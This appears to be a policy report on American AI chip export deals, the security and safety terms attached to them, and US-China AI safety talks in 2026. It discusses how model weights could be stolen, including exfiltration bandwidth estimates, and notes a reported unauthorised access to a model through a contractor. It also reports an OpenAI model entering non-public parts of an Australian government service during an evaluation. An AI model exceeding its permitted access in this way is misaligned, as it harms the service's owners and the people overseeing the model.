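The government also lent 4,096 H100s to Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to train models in Indian languages. Sarvam presented two of them, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the AI summit India hosted in February 2026. Both are much smaller than frontier models, but a model that handles Tamil or Marathi well on modest hardware may be more useful to an Indian state government than a stronger one that costs far more to run.

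India's caution about Chinese AI has gone beyond concern over a model's Chinese origin. In January 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers to keep users' data in the country. In the same week the finance ministry told its staff not to use DeepSeek or the American chatbot ChatGPT on office devices, because it was equally concerned about confidential data with both.

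On 20 February 2026, days after Sarvam presented its models, India signed the Pax Silica declaration. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) called this another sign that India and the United States were resetting relations after a turbulent year in which Trump had imposed 50 per cent tariffs on many Indian goods. India had little to lose by signing. It had already kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, and it wanted both foreign investment in chip factories and an alternative to Chinese rare earths.

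Self-reliance is expensive, and India has paid for only a small part of it. In late 2025 Google and Microsoft promised to invest $15 billion and $17.5 billion in India over the following four to five years, together 26 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Indian companies will therefore do much of their AI work in American-owned data centres. The models on India's own servers would keep running after an American cut-off, but Sarvam would struggle to train a much larger model without new chips.

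## What conditions access has carried, compared across the cases

Most buyers of American chips have had to promise, in some form, that China will not be able to use them. The known terms cover theft, diversion, and Chinese customers, suppliers and owners. Anthropic made the clearest published commitments on testing a model and reporting its misuse in June 2026, to get its two models back on sale. Those commitments bind an American developer, not a foreign state.

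In the table, "unpublished" means that conditions exist, or very probably exist, but nobody has released the text.

| Case | What was granted | Political price | Security conditions | Safety conditions | Who checks | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Chips up to a national cap, more for validated companies | Government assurances, less reliance on Chinese suppliers | Guarded sites, isolated weights, customer checks | Ban on uses that enable repression | BIS and outside assessors | Loss of validated status |
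| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Investment and cloud technology | G42's break with Huawei | Customer checks, no model training by Chinese companies | "Responsible AI", details unpublished | Microsoft, with both governments overseeing | Financial penalties through London arbitration |
| G42 and Humain licences, 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | Investment in the United States | Unpublished | None known | BIS | Unpublished |
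| UAE rule, July 2026 | Chips without a licence for listed buyers | Support against Iran, plan to make G42 American | No transfer to unlisted users | None | BIS, but not shipment by shipment | Export penalties, possible blacklisting |
| Firebird, Armenia | About 47,000 chips | Part of the peace talks with Azerbaijan | Unpublished | None known | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| H200 sales to China | Chips for approved companies | 25 per cent tariff | Customer vetting, limits on volume | None known | Exporters and BIS | Export penalties |
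| Southeast Asia and Brazil, November 2026 | Chips under licence | Help against evasion | Licence needed to serve large Chinese customers | None known | Suppliers and BIS | Export penalties, trade measures against governments |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nothing from foreign governments | Approved users for Mythos 5 | Work on risks, testing, reports of malicious activity | Commerce Department | Return of the controls |
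| Britain's AISI | Models for testing before release | None announced | Unpublished | Testing is the purpose | Developers | Loss of access |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips | $1.2 trillion economic partnership | Physical security, remote access, customer checks | None announced | BIS | Unpublished |
| American export programme | Help with sales and finance | Choice of American technology | No Chinese members or models | None known | Commerce Department | No penalty for buyers known |

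### Terms about China and terms about AI

The agreement between Microsoft and G42 has the most specific known remedy against a foreign buyer. Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (2024) reports that G42 must identify who uses Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. It could then seek G42's assets in many countries without relying on Emirati courts.

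The companies call this contract an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) describes both governments as supporting and overseeing it. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing.

Part of the agreement may concern safety. Microsoft (2025) says the agreement covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, customer checks and "responsible AI", which could mean testing models for dangerous capabilities or a statement of principles. G42 also has its own frontier safety policy, one of twelve covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such policies typically name capabilities that would call for new precautions. But G42 can rewrite its policy, and no published licence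 refers to it.

Even less is public about the conditions on the chip licences, since American law generally keeps licence applications confidential. When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, BIS was still "engaging" with both companies about the requirements, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025), so the details may not have been final. The "reporting" that the department demanded probably concerns where the chips are and who uses them. It might also cover accidents or misuse, but no official has said so.

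Terms on China have been uneven too. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* asks whether Saudi Arabia has avoided a break with China like G42's because the US-Saudi relationship is too large for Washington to insist on one. Even in the Emirates, the break did not extend to the whole state. Lawfare noted that in 2025 the government services platform TAMM still ran on the cloud of the Chinese company Tencent.

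The lack of safety terms can reasonably be defended. A seller of chips cannot test a model that nobody has trained yet, and a bank that runs a chatbot on 500 chips has little to test. Security terms also prevent some harm from AI itself, because a thief who has a model's weights can strip out its safeguards and pass it on, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. But they do nothing about an authorised customer who misuses a model or an authorised chip owner who trains a dangerous one. The Diffusion Rule's limits on training abroad addressed the second problem, but the US government has repealed them.

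### What it takes to protect model weights

The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sets out five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers a system can probably stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
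| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

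The attackers that worry American officials most are at the bottom of this table. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. For SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) envisions the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Limits on outgoing data show why these levels are so hard to combine with an ordinary cloud business. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. To copy one terabyte out in six months, a thief needs a connection of only

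10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

At about four bytes a token, the same connection could carry some 16,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 300 people reading answers at 50 tokens a second. A data centre serving a whole region needs a far faster connection, which could also carry the weights out much sooner. The Diffusion Rule dealt with this by restricting what fast connections could do. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether limits on output rates work at all, and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

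Another approach is confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of the machine while a chip works on it. Brad Smith of Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that model weights could not yet be encrypted during use, and that promising methods were at least a year away. In the meantime he was considering a "vault within a vault", a locked section of the data centre for the chips and weights. By March 2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips offered some of this protection, but Thiergart and colleagues found that it still depended on the server's main processor and that commercial designs did not account for physical attack. Physical attack is a serious concern abroad, where the host government controls the police, the power supply and the road to the building.

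RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5. The task force behind the 2026 draft hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its plan cuts the network off from the outside world and keeps the model weights in enclaves that each occupy a single building. That would suit a laboratory training models for its own research, but not a campus in Abu Dhabi built to serve customers in Mumbai and Nairobi.

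No foreign deal is publicly known to reach SL4. The Diffusion Rule's terms came closest on paper, since they included separate storage for weights and FedRAMP High, which RAND lists under SL4. G42 says its Regulated Technology Environment screens staff, logs activity and follows the principles of NIST SP 800-53, an American government security catalogue. G42 does not claim to meet any RAND level, and those features would fit SL3 at least as well as SL4. Its ownership is a further difficulty, because at SL4 RAND wants a company to vet its investors and anyone else with influence over it, and Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, is the security adviser of a foreign state.

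It would be odd to hold G42 to a standard that American developers miss, because guards and windowless server rooms in the Gulf will not protect weights that a spy can steal more easily in California. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at about SL3. It also describes how an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The group used the model but is not reported to have taken its weights.

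### Before and after delivery

Washington has the most leverage while a buyer is still waiting for a licence, because a company that already has its chips has much less reason to spend money on extra security. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* describes how G42 tried to win approval with security systems built to "meet and exceed license conditions" while its licence was still pending in 2025.

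Suppose a buyer is due 100,000 chips a year for five years. If it breaks the terms after the first delivery, Washington can withhold 400,000 chips. After the fourth delivery, Washington can withhold only 100,000. The buyer can keep running the 400,000 it already has, because export officials cannot switch them off and would need the host government's consent to collect them.

Delivering chips in yearly batches lets the United States withhold later ones if the buyer breaks its terms. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) proposed making each year's Emirati imports depend on compliance so far, with reports on the chips between shipments. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, calls for "snapback clauses", which would restore restrictions automatically after a violation. In April 2026 the State Department was still tying exports to compliance, promising the Emirates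 continued chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Three months later BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42, which it expected to reduce applications by about 50 a year, according to the rule in the Federal Register.

Washington keeps some leverage after the chips are delivered, because a data centre's owner will want to replace chips that fail and buy newer ones that do the same work with less electricity. The owner also wants software updates and access to American models, which Washington can interrupt within hours, as it showed in June. The July rule also left BIS's controls on particular users in force, so BIS could still blacklist G42 and cut it off from new chips and most other American technology.

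Using that power would lose business for the American companies that build and sell in the Emirates, and the host could retaliate. Just Security suggested in 2025 that a Gulf government in a dispute could freeze its payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Microsoft keeps legal ownership of the equipment it installs in G42's buildings, but that would offer little protection if soldiers came to take it. Given these risks, a threat to use the power is believable after a serious betrayal, such as shipping thousands of chips to China, but much less so after a late audit or a missing log, which are the violations an inspector is more likely to find.

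### Who does the checking

The monitoring falls mostly to BIS, which is small for the job. Its head told Congress in July that his enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas, and was "spread too thin" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Nvidia took in $122 million about every two and a half hours in its latest quarter. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects, nearly five for each BIS enforcement official abroad, and those officials also have to watch for illegal exports of other goods, from drones to machine tools.

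The administration asked for $301 million for the unit in the 2027 financial year, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. It requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, up from $235 million the year before (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Both requests predate the November rule, which gave BIS five more countries to license and data centres worldwide to police. Money may not be the only problem, since the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan even though its funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024.

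BIS has become far more willing to punish companies. Kessler said its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In the past year it announced settlements of $252 million with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and $95 million with Cadence over design software. Both are American companies with a great deal to lose in the United States, whereas a state-backed buyer in the Gulf or a shell company in Southeast Asia is much harder to fine. BIS therefore relies on exporters to watch their customers, although exporters earn nothing by finding a reason to refuse a sale.

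### Nuclear cooperation agreements

The United States has a much older system for selling dangerous technology. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until its government has signed a cooperation agreement. A country without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all its nuclear material and promise not to build nuclear explosives. It needs American consent to re-export what it has bought or to reprocess the fuel. If it tests a bomb or ends the inspections, the United States can demand the material and equipment back. The president submits each agreement to Congress, which has a set period to block it.

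The United Arab Emirates signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 2009 and went further than US law required by agreeing not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Both processes can turn a power programme into a source of bomb material. If the Emirates broke that promise, the United States could end cooperation and ask for its exports back. In return for the promise, the United States assured the Emirates that no other country in the Middle East without nuclear weapons would get better terms.

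The July 2026 chip rule involves the same two governments but has almost none of these features. BIS published it without prior public comment, it took effect the same day, and Congress had no vote. It contains no Emirati promise about what the country will not build and sets up no outside inspectorate. Hussain does, however, describe the Emirates' system for controlling sensitive exports, the only one of its kind in the Gulf, as modelled largely on nuclear cooperation.

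The nuclear comparison fails in several places. Enrichment is a separate industrial process, and a country can forgo it and still run reactors on imported fuel. AI models are trained and run on the same chips, so a promise not to train large models would be harder to define and much easier to break secretly. Inspectors can weigh uranium and sample walls for traces of it, but computation leaves no such residue, and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Returning stolen model weights would also achieve little, since the thief can keep a copy.

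Control of supply gives Washington more leverage over buyers of AI chips than over buyers of nuclear reactors. A country that dislikes American nuclear terms can buy a reactor from Russia or China, and the Emirates bought its four from South Korea. A country that wants large numbers of the best AI chips still has no alternative to American suppliers. Chip buyers also have to come back sooner, because chips go out of date within a few years, while a reactor can run for sixty.

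### Whether stricter terms would drive buyers away

The nuclear record gives some support to the view that strict terms lose customers. Taiwan accepted a ban on enrichment and reprocessing in its 2014 agreement, but Vietnam made no binding promise to forgo either in its agreement that year. Saudi Arabia would not renounce enrichment, and its talks with Washington went on for more than a decade.

Chip buyers have complained about American terms but kept buying. Just Security reports that Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated with the United States by the summer of 2026, after long delays to their chips, but they lobbied the White House rather than turning to Huawei. Gulf investors have started to hedge in a milder way. MGX put more money into a data centre near Paris for the French developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco invested in a French quantum computing company, though neither investment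 gives the Gulf a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

The risk of delay is a more serious objection to strict conditions than the risk that buyers will defect. Buyers cannot hold electricity contracts and construction loans open indefinitely while they wait for a licence, and if a deal is still unfinished after an election, a new administration may not want it. But the known causes of delay in the Gulf were disagreements within the American government and pressure for investment, as well as security concerns. A buyer can design a building to meet a strict standard if it knows the standard in advance, but G42 and Humain had to negotiate theirs in private, in the same talks as the investment pledges.

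## What the deals did to the spread of AI capability

No country in the Gulf or the Caucasus has announced a frontier model trained on chips it obtained from the United States. But a state can gain AI capability without training such a model. Its companies can rent chips abroad, download or steal a finished model's weights, or train their own model on another model's answers (distillation). American policy changed who could buy and rent chips much more than it changed who could copy a finished model.

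| Way to gain capability | Widened by | Narrowed by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on imported chips | Gulf and Armenian deals, H200 sales | Licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil | Good for chips approved, weak for models trained |
| Renting chips abroad | The UAE rule of July 2026, until November | Remote-access rule | Individual arrangements, no total |
| Stealing weights | More foreign sites able to host models | Security conditions, where they exist | No reported theft from a site in these deals |
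| Downloading weights | No case directly | Chip controls on Chinese developers, indirectly | Strong, because the weights are public |
| Distillation | No case directly | The June order, briefly, and limits on who can use Mythos | Mostly accusations by American developers |

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. The collection is the work of a research group that traces chips through customs records.

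The deals have so far moved little of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. G42, Humain and Firebird have licences for 111,000 GB300s between them. At 8-bit speeds, that is:

111,000 × 40,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 280,000 H100s

This is 1.6 per cent of the total, and the companies have not received all of these chips. Qatar's 300,000 chips would add about 4.4 per cent, but they will arrive over two years, and the total will grow quickly in that time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

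Permission to buy chips also matters less than the size of these licences suggests. German companies could buy AI chips freely throughout this period, yet *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. It also finds no major working AI cluster in Italy, Australia or South Korea. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimate that a large data centre takes 42 months from approval to first operation in Germany, compared with 22 in the Emirates before the war with Iran.

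A chip's location does not determine who controls it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and some of that compute is outside the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that people in other countries can use many of these machines remotely. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) adds that a government does not automatically control a company whose headquarters or factory is in its country.

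### Training a model on imported chips

G42's first licence was large enough to train a frontier model of 2025. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 35,000 GB300s perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. They would reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 33 days. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take the same chips five and a half months. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.1, which took 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, in a little over a day.

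G42 has a greater shortage of AI workers than of chips. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15 per cent of the Emirates' AI workers were educated there, compared with nearly 70 per cent in the United States and more than 90 per cent in Israel. A war gives foreign engineers a reason to leave. Recent Gulf partnerships mostly apply existing AI. G42 is working with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools, and Saudi Aramco is working with IBM on industrial uses. The reasoning model that G42 released in 2025 was built on Alibaba's Qwen.

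The deals have therefore given the UAE the means to train a frontier model sooner than it otherwise could have, especially since July 2026, when BIS stopped limiting how many chips G42 could buy. It is unclear whether G42 will train one.

More chips would have made a quicker difference in China, which has the engineers to use them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's implied total of about two million. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would add nearly another third. Washington approved that increase, but Beijing prevented most of it. China cannot easily make up the difference with domestic chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

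### Renting chips abroad

There is no reliable public figure for how much of their computing Chinese developers do abroad. Customs records count a chip in Johor as Malaysian even if a company in Beijing uses it, so China's real share of the world's compute is higher than 10 per cent. To gain one more percentage point by renting, Chinese companies would need the equivalent of 171,000 H100s, or about 68,000 Blackwell chips. That is about thirty times the 2,300 Blackwell chips in the Jakarta data centre that INF Tech arranged to use.

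Larger ones probably exist. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026), a *New York Times* report in Portuguese translation, describes American and Chinese technology companies investing billions of dollars in Malaysian data centres. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in *The Straits Times*, adds that Chinese companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train models as well as to serve local customers.

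Whatever the amount, it has not ended the compute shortage. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked compute, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of a *South China Morning Post* report. The November remote-access rule should worsen the shortage, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most careful estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI's comparison, which runs to December 2025, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute judged that leading Chinese open-weight models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier,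 compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

Other sources describe the race as nearly over. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 per cent, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent. CAISI's results show how a small percentage and a gap of many months can both be right:

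| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

On the easier tests, both models are near the maximum, so their scores cannot differ much. CAISI combines all its tests on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so the American model's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task where DeepSeek has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

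CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the outcome, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model had appeared only about two months behind. CAISI compared only publicly released models, which excluded Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the full gap was probably larger.

It is harder to say how much of the lead comes from chip controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* credits the controls with helping to produce it, and argues that closing the loopholes would let the United States build a lead of years. Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, blamed both the controls and a lack of capital for the Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute. A lack of funding is a serious rival explanation, since private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States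 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. The controls very probably slowed Chinese developers, as several of them have complained, but the seven-month gap cannot be credited to the controls alone.

### Stolen and downloaded weights

It is reasonable to worry that the July 2026 rule made theft of frontier weights in the Emirates more likely, because every site that serves a frontier model needs a copy of its weights. So far, though, nobody has reported such a theft from a data centre built under these deals.

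Downloading open-weight models is legal and already common. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that the leading Chinese open models have licences that put almost no limits on using, changing or sharing the weights. A state that cannot get an American model can therefore be running a fairly recent Chinese one the same day, if it has the chips.

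Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives the best indication of what this means for dangerous abilities. It largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in general use, but British and American government testers found it much weaker at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models took full control of the target in about half of the cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

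The testers also tried Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had a deliberately built attack path and no defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected organisations. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

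An order like the one on Anthropic's models in June 2026 cannot restrict a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. It can still delay the spread of the strongest abilities, because the open models were clearly weaker at hacking.

Chip controls affect open models at an earlier stage, by limiting what Chinese developers can train. A model trained on rented chips in Johor can be running in Lagos or São Paulo a day after its release, so the November rule may slow the spread of AI to many countries besides China. The controls may also have encouraged open release, because a developer without enough chips to serve foreign customers loses less by letting them run the model themselves. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese AI industry partly constrained by the controls and organised around open development. But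 open release also wins users and reputation, so Chinese companies would probably have published many of these weights even without the controls.

### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a model, a developer opens accounts with the model's owner, sends prompts that cover the skills it wants, and collects the answers. It then adjusts its own model's weights until that model gives similar answers. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work, and train on the grades.

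Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to AskFuzz's *China's AI software boom shifts to digital employees*. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. A model with a trillion weights would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold, more than 500 times as many. Distillation on this scale can teach a model to reason through a problem or write good code, but it cannot replace the basic training, so the developer still needs many chips.

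The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that distillation saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Outsiders can hardly check this estimate without knowing what DeepSeek would have built without Claude's answers. CAISI's results are partly consistent with the accusation. A model trained to imitate another might do well on familiar problems and worse on unfamiliar ones, as DeepSeek V4 did. But the same pattern would appear if a company picked tests that flattered its model.

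None of the chip deals affected distillation. The June order stopped it only for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Restricting Mythos to approved organisations does more to prevent it, since a small number of known customers cannot easily hide millions of suspicious queries.

Washington has looked for other remedies. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) lists a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and an arrangement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to counter adversarial distillation. It argues from a Chinese perspective that distillation is a widely accepted technique which American companies have relabelled as theft. Developers do commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones, but using false accounts to distil a competitor's model is different. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent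 threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that do this, while supporting open models.

### What falling costs do to denial

Denying a country chips makes AI more expensive for it, but AI keeps getting cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose that export controls make a certain capability ten times too expensive for a country. At that rate the barrier lasts:

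12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 11 months

A hundredfold cost barrier lasts less than two years, but costs fall at very different rates on different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. A tenfold barrier would last about nine months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

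These figures measure the cost of running models at a fixed level of ability, so they do not show that a relative lead disappears. The leader's costs fall too, and it can spend the savings on better models. Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones since 2023, even though prices fell throughout that time.

Chip controls can therefore keep helping Washington give American companies or armed forces better AI than China's for years, but denying access can only delay the spread of a particular ability, such as finding serious flaws in common software. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Export licences for data-centre chips do not restrict the use of those models. The delay is useful only if somebody repairs the software in the meantime, as Anthropic's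 Glasswing partners were meant to do.

The same trend changes what a buyer can do with a fixed stock of chips. G42's first 35,000 chips will make up a smaller share of the world's compute each year, which will make them less useful for competing at the frontier. But as developers find more efficient methods, those chips will run a model of any given ability more cheaply. G42 will still miss the savings that come from newer chips.

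### American-run data centres abroad

David Sacks defended the Emirati deal of May 2025 by saying that most of the computing power would be "owned & operated by American cloud companies", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. If Microsoft runs the chips, for example, the Emirates cannot train a model on them without Microsoft's agreement, and Microsoft has to obey the US government. On this view, a data centre abroad spreads the use of AI but not the ability to build it. CNAS (2025) supported more secure data centres in the Gulf on similar grounds, with safeguards to keep the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute.

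Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think the host gains more than this. They argue that the countries that host these data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it, and they want more of the centres built in democracies. In CEPA's account of how that influence might work, Gulf governments would have long-term leverage over American developers if those developers came to depend on Gulf electricity to train their models.

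The evidence so far supports Sacks on training, but there is little evidence about leverage because the largest sites are unfinished. His argument also covers only the chips that American companies own, which make up two-thirds of Qatar's allowance and four-fifths of the chips in the original Emirati plan. That excludes Humain's data centres and the chips that G42 buys for itself. If G42 becomes an American company, its chips will formally be American-owned, but the buildings and many of the staff will still be in Abu Dhabi.

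American ownership also does little to prevent theft. A Microsoft data centre in the Gulf that serves a frontier model holds the same weights as one in Virginia, but the host's security services and Iran's missiles can reach it more easily. An American company could keep its most valuable weights at home and serve Gulf customers over a network, though responses would be slower. The foreign site would then be useful mainly for smaller models, and much less attractive to a government that wants the best models.

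The war may limit the number of such sites more than any rule does. The Carnegie researchers ranked the Emirates first of ten countries for the value of a new data centre before the fighting. In their scenario of a prolonged war, the country falls to sixth, about 8 per cent behind the United States.

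## Access and international agreement on AI safety

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and in November Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping both wanted "minimum guardrails" on AI. Neither government listed chips among the terms, and the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the November meeting. Bargaining over access has therefore not stopped the two countries from discussing safety. But it has not produced a firm public safety commitment from any foreign government, and there is little sign that the United States has asked for one.

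### The incident channel

AI safety became a topic at the US-China summits through trade talks. According to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026), economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September while preparing for Xi's state visit to Washington. Trump lowered expectations on 24 September, saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and adding that China felt the same way, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). However, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House that day.

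Both governments published the results two days later. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in November and a "communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same wording but called the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

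Neither government has explained who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

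In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accidentally entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Had the service been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report and how much to reveal about the model, and Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe them. Even a poorly defined communication channel would make the American account easier to believe, because a prompt warning is more credible than an explanation offered after the victim has discovered the intrusion.

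### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the November talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing.

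Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not define a major operation, and under this wording a human could be "involved" by choosing every target or by approving a whole campaign that software had planned.

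The Chinese accounts are more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The fuller Chinese-language report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

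| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
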